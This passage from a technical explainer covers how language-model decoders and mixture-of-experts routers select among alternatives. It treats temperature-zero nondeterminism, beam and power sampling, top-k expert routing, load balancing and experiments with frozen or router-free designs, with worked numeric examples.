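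Yellott also reached the same result from a weaker condition. Suppose a person choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered five identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies.

Economists use the same mathematics in random-utility models, which split an option's value into a part that depends on its observable features and a part that only the chooser knows. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax of the observable part. The choices look random to the economist even if the chooser always picks the best option.

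Yellott calls two theories equivalent for a kind of experiment if no possible result could lead us to reject one and keep the other. Luce's axiom and Thurstone's model with Gumbel noise are equivalent in this sense for every choice experiment, although only Thurstone's model describes an inner process. A language model's choices are likewise limited evidence of how it made them. Independent scores, fixed noise and an argmax are enough to make it pick the better option more often, split its choices evenly between close options and keep stable odds as the list changes, so these patterns don't show that it weighed the options carefully. They don't rule out a learned comparison either, because the scores themselves may come from one.

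### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight model. Given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

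All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

This happens because computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the usual software changes the order of addition with the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change the logits for yours. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

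Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models of up to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different text in the two formats. Whether the token changed at a given step depended mostly on the gap between the top two logits, compared with how much the error changed that gap. The amount of error built up through the layers did not predict which steps changed. Recalculating the output layer more precisely whenever the gap was small raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of graphics chip.

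Near-ties seem to be common in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the top two tokens in these models often had very similar probabilities, so a rounding difference early in the text could lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer. These changes were enough to affect the models' measured accuracy.

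"New York City" appeared in eight of 1,000 runs, even though the weights and the prompt were the same in every run. The difference came from rounding and a fixed rule that selects the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

### Search over whole sequences

All the rules so far choose one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the most probable text does not always begin with the most probable first token.

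Suppose a text has two tokens, each either X or Y. XY has a probability of 0.40, YX 0.32 and YY 0.28, and XX never occurs. The first token is Y with a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding starts with Y and produces YX. It misses the most probable text, XY, because that text starts with X.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts. At each step, the decoder extends every partial text with possible next tokens, multiplies the probabilities (or adds their logarithms) and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2 in this example, it keeps both X and Y after the first step, extends both and finds XY. In longer texts, it can still miss the most probable one if it drops that text's beginning.

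Iyyer's (2021) lecture slides, *Decoding from language models*, give k as usually 5 to 10 for translation and show how changing only k affects a chatbot's reply. In the example, a person says that they eat mostly fresh, raw food. With k = 1, which is greedy decoding, the chatbot replies "I love to eat healthy and eat healthy". With k = 3, it claims to be a nurse who does not eat raw food. From k = 6 upwards, it asks what the person does for a living.

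A more thorough search doesn't always give a better reply. Iyyer notes that very wide beams make translations too short and chat replies generic. The decoder searches for probable text, and the most probable reply is often bland.

Beam search can be used to draw random samples. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) shows how, by extending the Gumbel-max trick to whole sequences. If beam search ranks texts by scores with suitable random noise added and keeps the top k, it draws k texts at random without repeats.

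Best-of-n is a simpler method in which the program samples n complete texts, scores each one and returns the text with the highest score. The score might come from the model's own probabilities, a set of software tests or another trained network. If the scorer reads one text at a time, this is independent scoring followed by an argmax, as in the output layer but with whole texts instead of tokens. A scorer that reads two texts together and picks the better one could contain a learned comparison, but that would not show whether the network that wrote the texts had learned one.

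Tree search adds lookahead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a network that takes a single position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A hand-written search program uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, the program adds a bonus to the average value found below each move so far, and follows the move with the highest total. The bonus is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability and the program has rarely tried. After many passes down the tree, the program plays the move that it has followed most often.

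In all of these methods, the decoding program compares alternatives, and the result determines what happens next. In beam search, the network processes "the poor" and "a poor" in separate runs, so its weights cannot compare them.

Training can blur the division between the network and the search. AlphaZero trains its network to predict which moves the search will favour, so the network's later move probabilities reflect the results of earlier searches. But a network can learn which move a search usually favours without learning to search, and its probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which it has learned.

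### A sampler that improves reasoning

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Karan and Du changed only how the decoder sampled text from language models that had no extra training in reasoning, leaving the weights unchanged. On several benchmarks, the models came close to the accuracy of copies trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and its successful answers are reinforced.

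One method samples from the "power distribution", which raises the probability of each whole text to a power α, set to 4, and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes probable texts even more probable. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 applies the same power to each token's probability separately, which can give very different results.

In the two-token example, a temperature of 1/4 gives X a probability of 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or about 16%, as the first token, so XY becomes less likely than its original 40%. In the power distribution, the weights of the three texts are 0.40⁴, 0.32⁴ and 0.28⁴, so XY has a probability of about 61%. X is the less likely first token, but it leads to the most likely text, while Y's probability is divided between two less likely ones. (Karan and Du give a similar example, whose probabilities sum to 0.9.)

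*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes Ji and colleagues' useful way to split this effect. A token's weight in the power distribution is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for the quality of its possible continuations. In the example, X's low-temperature weight is 0.4⁴ and its factor is 1. Y's weight is 0.6⁴, about five times as large, but its factor is only 0.13. Their method estimates these factors by having the model write sample continuations, so the lookahead happens in extra runs of the network, which a program controls.

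Calculating the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method from the 1950s:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens, at a temperature of 1/4 for the reasoning tasks.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
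3. The program calculates an acceptance probability from the likelihoods of the old and new versions, then keeps the new version with that probability and the old one otherwise.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the program moves on to the next block. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

At a temperature of 1/α, most of the acceptance formula cancels. Let Z_t be the sum, over all possible next tokens, of their probabilities raised to the power α. This is the number that low-temperature sampling divides by at each step, as the short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes clear. The acceptance probability becomes

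min(1, Π_t Z_t(new) / Π_t Z_t(old))

Z_t is close to 1 when the network puts nearly all the probability on one token and much smaller when it spreads the probability out. The program therefore favours versions in which the network's predictions were more confident along the way. In the example, it always accepts a change from YX to XY, but accepts the reverse change only about 13% of the time.

Karan and Du tested three small models on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared the sampler with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, which they applied using mathematics problems only. Some of their results, in per cent correct, are:

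| Model and benchmark | Original model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling produces large gains, but lowering the temperature achieves much of the same improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lower temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 percentage points gained. Power sampling's largest advantage over reinforcement learning, on Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to poor training, which left the model worse at programming than before. On a test of general helpfulness, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling for the same model.

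The sampler also needs much more computation. Karan and Du estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. More probable text is not always better. Accuracy was highest at α = 4, and they expected no benefit from pushing further toward the most probable text.

Power sampling brought little benefit in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method, with the same α and number of rewrites, to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding and 9.6% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 90 earlier problems, it solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding's 11.1%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from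 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. With so few problems and only one greedy run, the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large gains seen on MATH500.

The network supplies probabilities for one text at a time, and the program selects which text to keep, so even where the sampler works, its success is not evidence that the network compares lines of reasoning. The results do show that these probabilities contain information about good reasoning that ordinary sampling does not use. They also make it hard to treat a benchmark score as a property of the weights alone, because a different decoder can raise it by 25 points.

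### Comparison in written reasoning

A strong objection to drawing the line between network and decoder in this way is that the decoder appends each chosen token to the text, which the network then reads on its next run. A model can therefore write down three options, list the advantages of each, mark them out of ten and recommend one. When it writes the recommendation, all the options and marks are in its input, and trained weights determine how it responds to them. It seems plainly wrong to say that such a system did not compare the options.

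The objection is right about the whole system. The network and decoder together form a loop in which each choice affects all later computation. The rounding errors described earlier are good evidence, since changing a single early token could lead a model to reason differently and reach a different answer. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the network can carry out in one run, but the loop removes this limit because every written token adds another run. This loop is usually what matters for predicting what a deployed system will do.

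However, the loop can compare things even if no single run of the network does. Independent scoring followed by one argmax cannot always find the second-largest of three numbers. Suppose instead that the network writes two answers in a row, setting the logit of each position to the number there, or to −100 if the text already contains that position. For (9, 5, 3), the first run gives logits of 9, 5 and 3, and the decoder writes "1". The second run gives −100, 5 and 3, and the decoder writes "2", the position of the second-largest number. For (1, 5, 3), the decoder writes "2" and then "3", which is also correct.

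In this example, each logit depends only on the number at its own position and on whether that position is already in the text. The argmax, rather than the weights, compares the numbers, and the text carries its result into the next run. Written reasoning in a real language model could work partly like this, with the decoder making a series of small selections that together produce a ranking.

The run that produces the recommendation may instead contain a learned comparison of the marks. Or the network may have favoured one option from the start and given it high marks for that reason, in which case the written comparison came after the choice. The text would read the same in all three cases.

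Editing the text can separate some of these possibilities. Suppose the model has given option 1 a mark of 7 and option 2 a 9, and is about to recommend option 2. An experimenter changes the 7 to a 10 and lets the model continue. If it now recommends option 1, the written marks influenced the recommendation. But a network that only copied each mark to its option's logit would also switch, because option 1 would now have the highest logit and the argmax would select it.

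## How a mixture-of-experts layer selects its experts

A decoder picks a token after the network has finished computing. Many large language models also apply a selection rule inside the network, in *mixture-of-experts* layers. An ordinary transformer layer applies the same multilayer perceptron to every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer has several, called experts, and runs only a few on each token. A small component called the router scores the experts, and a fixed rule selects those with the highest scores.

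A mixture-of-experts design adds weights to a model without adding much computation. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores 256 experts, and eight of them run, along with one shared expert that always runs.

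### From scores to a weighted sum

Let h be the vector at one position in the text as it enters the layer. In the most common method, token-choice routing, the layer then takes four steps:

1. The router multiplies h by a trained matrix P, which has one row for each expert. The result, g = Ph, contains one score per expert.
2. A top-k rule keeps the k highest scores.
3. Softmax turns these k scores into weights w_i that sum to one.
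4. The k selected experts process h, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights: y = Σ w_i E_i(h).

The layer adds y to the residual stream, and the next layer takes over.

Suppose there are four experts, k is 2, and h = (2, 1). If the rows of P are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores are 2, 1, 3 and −2. Top-k keeps experts 3 and 1, and the softmax of their scores, 3 and 2, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 3 outputs (1, −2) and expert 1 outputs (3, 2), then y is about (1.54, −0.92).

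*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) describes this version, but other versions calculate the weights differently. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives a formula that applies softmax to all the scores before top-k, which would make the weights 0.66 and 0.24. DeepSeek-V3 applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−g_i)), to each score separately and rescales the selected values to sum to one, which would give 0.52 and 0.48. All three versions select experts 3 and 1, because the sigmoid, like softmax, preserves order. The two softmax versions mix the outputs in the same ratio, about 2.7 to 1, although the second makes y smaller. The sigmoid version mixes them almost equally.

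The router first scores each expert independently, as in the output layer, and top-k, which has no trained parameters, then compares the scores. Unlike in the output layer, the network keeps computing after this selection, and the result determines which weights it uses. The relative scores of two experts therefore affect what the network computes next, but this meets only half of the definition of a learned comparison, because trained weights do not make the comparison. A router with a hidden layer could compare the experts' scores with one another before top-k, much as a few ReLUs can find the second-largest of three numbers, but a single matrix cannot.

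### Scoring before execution

NVIDIA divides the work of the layer into four stages: route, dispatch, compute and combine. The experts are usually spread across many graphics chips, so after routing, the software sends each token to the chips that hold its selected experts, which then run. Routing comes first because running every expert before selecting a few would save no computation.

As a result, the router scores the experts without using their outputs. In the example, experts 2 and 4 never run. Retraining expert 2 until its output for this h was ideal would leave the scores at 2, 1, 3 and −2. Replacing expert 3 with a network that outputs only zeros would not change them either, so the layer would still select expert 3 and give it a weight of 0.73. A high score is at best a prediction that the expert suits the token. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, call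 it "a prediction without available labels".

The input to the next layer's router already contains y, so later routing can depend on the outputs of experts 3 and 1, but not on the outputs that experts 2 and 4 would have produced.

During training, the experts' outputs do influence the scores. If L is the loss, and softmax runs over the selected scores only, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂g_i = w_i (∂L/∂y) · (E_i(h) − y)

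With two selected experts, 3 and 1, the gradient for expert 3 becomes

∂L/∂g_3 = w_3 w_1 (∂L/∂y) · (E_3(h) − E_1(h))

Training raises expert 3's score if shifting the mixture from expert 1's output toward expert 3's would reduce the loss. Training therefore does compare the experts' results, just as it makes tokens compete under cross-entropy, but only the matrix P remains of this comparison afterwards.

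This comparison covers only the experts that ran. Li (2026) points out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that an unselected expert receives no gradient from the token. With k = 1, the gradient above is zero, because the softmax of a single score is always 1. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models and found that those with one active expert did worse than the trend for the others predicted. They suspect that the rows of the router's matrix cannot calibrate against one another when each token updates only one row.

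The experts also adapt to the router. Lv and colleagues note that a badly chosen expert may adjust its weights to handle the tokens it receives, and become worse at what it did well before. A router's prediction that an expert suits certain tokens can therefore become true because the router sent them to that expert, so good performance after training does not show that the router originally picked the best expert.

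The router scores experts before they run, so it does not evaluate their outputs. Predicted quality can still be a good score for choosing among experts, just as people can compare dishes on a menu without tasting them. In token-choice routing, the top-k operation compares these predictions.

### Alternative computations

An expert is also a different kind of alternative from a chess move or an answer to a question. Selecting expert 3 over expert 7 means applying expert 3's weights to h instead of expert 7's. In the question about the colour of corn, no expert stands for yellow or for the letter B. Two experts could both make B more likely, and the same expert could make B more likely on one prompt and C more likely on the next.

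Selecting experts differs from choosing an action because the layer can combine its selections in a weighted sum. It can add 73% of one expert's output to 27% of another's, whereas a chess player must choose one move. The layer also selects experts for every token in the prompt, before the model starts generating an answer, and each mixture-of-experts layer selects again from its own set. Pan and colleagues report that some experts seem to specialise in punctuation or proper nouns, which are kinds of input rather than actions.

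Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, measured how the number of experts affects the output. OLMoE, an open model, normally runs eight experts per token in each layer. When they reduced this to four or six, the probability of the next token barely changed in about 60% of cases, mostly for numbers and function words. It changed dramatically in 10–15% of cases, mostly for content words. Many selections therefore have little effect on what the model predicts. This is a mild test, though, because it removes the lowest-scoring experts, which usually contribute least.

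### Balancing the load

If training rewards only accurate prediction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts learn faster, so routers choose them even more often. The chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle, and the rarely chosen experts learn little.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that training minimises along with the prediction loss:

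L_balance = α · n · Σ f_i P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is expert i's share of the assignments in a batch, P_i is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the term. With four experts and an even spread, n Σ f_i P_i equals 1. If one expert has 70% of both the assignments and the probability, and the others have 10% each, it equals 2.08. The shares f_i come from counting, so no gradient passes through them and they act as fixed multipliers on the P_i. In the second example, the term therefore penalizes the popular expert's probability seven times as heavily as each of the others.

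A trained router's scores are therefore a compromise between predicting well and keeping the hardware busy. A token may go to its second-best expert because the best one is heavily used. This can reduce quality only slightly, or even improve it. In one of the models that Lv and colleagues trained, adding the balancing loss raised average accuracy from 43.3% to 43.7%, and Li and colleagues found that quality changed little across a wide range of balancing settings. However, Pan and colleagues warn that a large α makes the model worse.

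DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses another method to balance load among its experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each expert has a bias, b_i, which the software adds to the expert's score before top-k selection. After every training step, a simple rule lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed amount and raises that of each underloaded one. The biases affect which experts run but not how the layer weights their outputs, because the weights come from the original scores.

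In the example, the sigmoid turns the four scores into 0.88, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.12. A bias of −0.05 for expert 3 lowers its total to 0.90, so the layer still selects experts 3 and 1, with the same weights of 0.52 and 0.48 as before. A bias of −0.3 lowers its total to 0.65, so the layer selects experts 1 and 2 instead, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, even though expert 3 has the highest score. The bias depends on how many other tokens went to expert 3 during training, not on this token.

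The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes an extreme case, a model that runs only one of the 96 experts in each layer per token. When its developers tried the bias method, the biases in the lower layers kept growing until the router's scores no longer influenced the selection. One expert received almost half of all tokens, about 40 times an even share, while the least-used expert received none. DeepSeek reports no such problem with its own model, which runs eight experts per token and also uses a very small balancing loss.

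An expert's location can also affect whether it runs. To limit traffic between machines, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to at most four of them. It ranks the machines by the sum of the highest scores among their experts, then selects experts only from the top-ranked machines. Suppose, in the example, that experts 1 and 2 share one machine, experts 3 and 4 share another, and each token may go to only one machine. Without biases, the first machine totals 1.61 and the second 1.07, so experts 1 and 2 run. Expert 3 has the highest score but is again not selected, this time because it shares a machine with the low-scoring expert 4.

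### When other tokens change the selection

So far, each token's experts have depended only on its own scores and on settings that are the same for all tokens. Many systems also limit how many tokens an expert can accept from a batch. Here are the scores of four tokens, the first of which is the token from the example:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
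| b | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| c | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With k = 2, tokens a, b and c all select experts 3 and 1, and token d selects experts 4 and 2. The four tokens make eight assignments, or two per expert if the load is even. Each expert's limit is this even share multiplied by a *capacity factor*. With a factor of 1, each expert has two places. If the software fills them in order, tokens a and b take all the places at experts 1 and 3, leaving none for token c.

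*MegaBlocks* (2022) describes a method in which the layer drops surplus tokens such as c, and their vectors continue along the residual stream without any expert's output. Li and colleagues mention that other systems send surplus tokens to the next-best expert with room. A capacity factor of 1.5 would give each expert three places and make room for token c, but four of the twelve places would stay empty.

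If tokens a and b had been absent, token c would have had both of its preferred experts, with the same vector and the same scores. Another user's prompt in the same batch could therefore change which weights process yours. This effect is larger than that of the rounding errors that make answers vary at temperature zero, because it can replace a whole step of computation. It doesn't arise in every model. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, and Li and colleagues found a small but consistent benefit from dropping none.

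*Expert-choice routing* is described in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). It uses the same scores but applies top-k down the columns of the table instead of along the rows, so every expert receives the same fixed number of tokens. With two tokens per expert, experts 1 and 3 both receive b and c, expert 2 receives a and d, and expert 4 receives c and d. Token c now has three experts, while token a has only expert 2, for which it has its third-highest score. If token c's scores for experts 1 and 3 fell to zero, token a would gain both experts even though its own scores had not changed. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that some tokens commonly get no expert under this rule.

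A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't compare a token with ones it hasn't written yet. Li gives this as one reason expert choice has not replaced token choice in text generators. Wen and colleagues faced the same problem with a rule that pools the scores of a whole sequence and gives some tokens more experts than others. For text generation, they compare each new token with the stored scores of earlier ones. They rejected pooling across a batch, partly because selecting across different users' requests could leak information between them.

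The new rule differs from ordinary top-k by only a few lines of code. After fine-tuning with two experts per token, OLMoE solved 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with the new rule and 12.7% with top-k. With the usual eight experts, the figures were 46.1% and 44.1%. The weights adapted to each rule during fine-tuning, so the gain doesn't come from the rule alone. But the programmers decided which scores are compared with each other, and the router's matrix has the same form under both rules.

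### Experts that start before the selection

Lv and colleagues wanted to base the selection on something the experts themselves compute. They first removed the routers from two existing models, Mixtral 8×7B and Phi-3.5-MoE. Every expert began to process each token and paused partway. The program then measured the length of each expert's internal vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and let only the experts with the longest vectors finish.

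Without its routers or any retraining, Mixtral scored up to 66.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 70.4% with them. Phi-3.5-MoE dropped from 78.2% to 38.0% at best, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mixtral's best result came from running all the experts to completion and ranking them by the length of their final outputs. This took three times as long as using the router and was less accurate, so access to an expert's output is not in itself an advantage if the selection rule measures only its length. However, both models had been trained with routers, so nothing in their training encouraged them to make these lengths informative.

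Lv and colleagues then trained models from scratch without routers, a design they call Autonomy-of-Experts. Each expert multiplies h by its own small matrix to produce a low-dimensional vector. Suppose four experts produce (3, 4), (1, 2), (0, 6) and (2, 2), whose lengths are 5, 2.2, 6 and 2.8. Top-k keeps experts 3 and 1, which have the longest vectors, and softmax converts those lengths into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The two experts then finish their calculations from the vectors they have already produced.

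Here the layer does compare vectors that the experts have computed, by their lengths. But top-k still makes the comparison, and each length still depends only on h and that expert's weights. Length also doesn't measure whether an expert's output helps, because an expert with large weights would produce long vectors either way. The paper reports a check for this, in which the experts within a layer settled at similar average lengths during training, apart from an early period.

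The new design was slightly more accurate. In models with 732 million weights, it averaged between 43.8% and 44.5% on eight tasks, depending on its settings, while the best version with a router averaged 43.7%. The router in these models had only 768 weights with which to score each expert of about 7 million weights. Giving the router as many weights as the new design uses for selection raised accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, so the router's small size seems to explain little of the difference. The fastest version of the new design ran at 97% of the speed of an ordinary model. But *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) points out that the wasted work grows with the number of experts, because all of them must start processing every token.

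Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, kept the internal vectors but removed the comparison between experts. Each expert subtracts its own trained bias from the length of its vector and runs if the result reaches a threshold shared by all. Without top-k or softmax, whether one expert runs does not affect whether another does, and the number of active experts varies from token to token. In their smallest models, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 31.2 with an ordinary router, 30.0 with Autonomy-of-Experts and 28.7 with the routing-free design. In their largest models, it was 24.6 with an ordinary router and 20.0 with the routing-free design, though these models had only about 0.8 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

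## Experiments that replace or probe the router

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, the router's matrix is the only trained part used only to score experts, and it is tiny. A GPT-2-size model with 12 layers, 8 experts per layer and hidden states of 768 numbers has about 74,000 router weights out of roughly 521 million. Researchers can freeze or remove the routers without changing the rest of the design, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

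### Four ways to score eight experts

Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, trained models of this size on text from the web. Every model ran the top two of eight experts on each token, and only the source of the eight scores differed:

- The *learned router* multiplies the hidden state h by a trained matrix, as usual.
- The *fixed random projection* uses a matrix of random numbers that never changes.
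- *Self-Routing* has no matrix. The last eight of the 768 numbers in h serve directly as the scores.
- *Random routing* draws new random scores on every pass and ignores the token.

They also trained a dense model, which has one ordinary multilayer perceptron per layer instead of experts. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

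| Source of the scores | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText perplexity | HellaSwag, % correct | PIQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 19.3 | 26.7 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Fixed random projection | 20.1 | 27.0 | 38.9 | 65.9 |
| Self-Routing | 18.9 | 27.4 | 39.0 | 67.4 |
| Random routing | 35.0 | 34.6 | 32.8 | 59.6 |
| Dense model | 31.6 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |

The three methods whose scores depend on the token performed about equally well. The model with random routing did worse than the dense model on all four tests, despite having about four times as many weights.

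The small differences among the top three are probably noise. The researchers trained the learned router and Self-Routing three times each from different random starting points. Validation loss averaged 2.711 for the learned router and 2.712 for Self-Routing, and LAMBADA perplexity averaged 21.5 ± 2.5 and 21.0 ± 1.4. Which eight numbers are used doesn't seem to matter either, since eight randomly chosen positions, instead of the last eight, gave a LAMBADA perplexity of 17.9 in a single run.

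The results were similar with two larger models based on the LLaMA design, where the validation losses of the two methods never differed by more than 0.004. The larger of these models had about two billion weights with eight experts per layer. Over three runs of the smaller LLaMA model, the fixed random projection was slightly worse than Self-Routing, with a loss of 2.850 against 2.838.

However, these comparisons leave out load balancing, which most developers would use with a learned router. In the smaller LLaMA model, adding a balancing loss improved the learned router from 2.842 to 2.821 but Self-Routing only from 2.838 to 2.833. The learned router's lead with balancing is larger than any of the gaps without it, though each figure comes from one run. The models are also small, with eight experts per layer, so it is unclear whether the method would work with the 256 in DeepSeek-V3, where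 the scores would take up 256 entries of the hidden state.

### How a network adapts to a fixed router

A frozen router can still produce useful scores because the scores also depend on the hidden state h. During training, the gradient passes back through the router's matrix to the earlier layers, which learn to produce values of h that yield useful scores.

In the example from the previous section, a trained matrix turned h = (2, 1) into the scores 2, 1, 3 and −2. With Self-Routing, the earlier layers could write those four numbers into the last four entries of a longer hidden state. Top-k would select experts 3 and 1 either way.

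More generally, suppose that P is a fixed random matrix and P′ is the matrix that training would have found. If the hidden state has at least as many entries as there are experts, the rows of P are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a matrix A such that PA = P′. Then

P(Ah) = P′h

and the earlier layers can make up for the missing training by producing Ah instead of h. In a real transformer this is harder, because every layer shares the residual stream and a change that suits one router can disturb another. But Mohamud and colleagues found signs of such an adjustment. When they plotted hidden states using only the eight routing entries, tokens for different experts formed clearer groups than when they used eight other entries.

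Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, had already found that a frozen router can work. Their GPT-2-size models had four experts per layer, two of them active. On English web text, perplexity was 22.63 with a learned router and 22.69 with a router frozen at its random starting values. When they replaced the router's weights with new random ones at every training step, perplexity rose to 26.88, above the 24.39 of a dense model that uses about as many weights per token. On Wikipedia articles in four languages, the frozen router had a slightly lower perplexity than the learned one, 9.81 against 9.91. They had enough compute for only one run of each.

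Fan and colleagues also report that a two-layer router, which could compare the experts' scores before top-k, performed no better than a one-layer router.

Training the router can still make learning faster and more reliable. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a third number. Each layer had four experts and ran one. With learned routers, all five models reached 99% accuracy, typically after about 10,000 passes through the training data. With frozen random routers, four of the five reached it, typically after about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance after 40,000.

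Random routing probably fails because the same token goes to different experts on different passes. Each expert then trains on a random sample of all tokens, so it can't specialise. This shows that the assignment has to depend on the token, but not that anything has to compare how well the experts would handle it.

In Self-Routing, a layer without router weights selected experts about as successfully as one with them, so good selection can't depend on a comparison that those weights make. The earlier layers may still compare the experts, just as they may compare answers before the output layer. Or they may compute eight independent scores and leave the comparison to top-k. The benchmark results fit both possibilities.

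### What a linear router can and cannot separate

If the hidden states matter so much, the similarity of two tokens' hidden states should largely predict the similarity of their scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this into a mathematical bound. Let h_i and h_j be the hidden states of two tokens, and let Π be the projection onto the few directions in which hidden states vary most. Then

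‖Ph_i − Ph_j‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. The first term on the right is the distance between the hidden states in the main directions, multiplied by the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The second term covers all other directions and is small if the main ones capture nearly all the variation. The proof splits h_i − h_j into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

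In the running example, the router's matrix multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most about 1.90. The hidden states (2, 1) and (2.1, 1) are 0.1 apart, so their scores can be at most 0.19 apart, and the actual distance is 0.17.

Similar scores usually select the same experts, but not always. The hidden state (1.01, 1) gives scores of 1.01, 1, 2.01 and −1.01, so experts 3 and 1 run. Changing it slightly to (0.99, 1) gives 0.99, 1, 1.99 and −0.99, so experts 3 and 2 run. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. For h = (2, 1), these scores are 2 and 1, so the selection stays the same if every score moves by less than 0.5.

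Wang and colleagues checked their bound on five trained models by comparing every pair of tokens in 16 passages. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while tokens with very different hidden states only sometimes did. In their abstract, they call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency. In the example, (2, 1) and (4, 2) are far apart but select the same two experts. A hidden state usually has many more entries than there are experts, so most changes to it have no effect on the scores.

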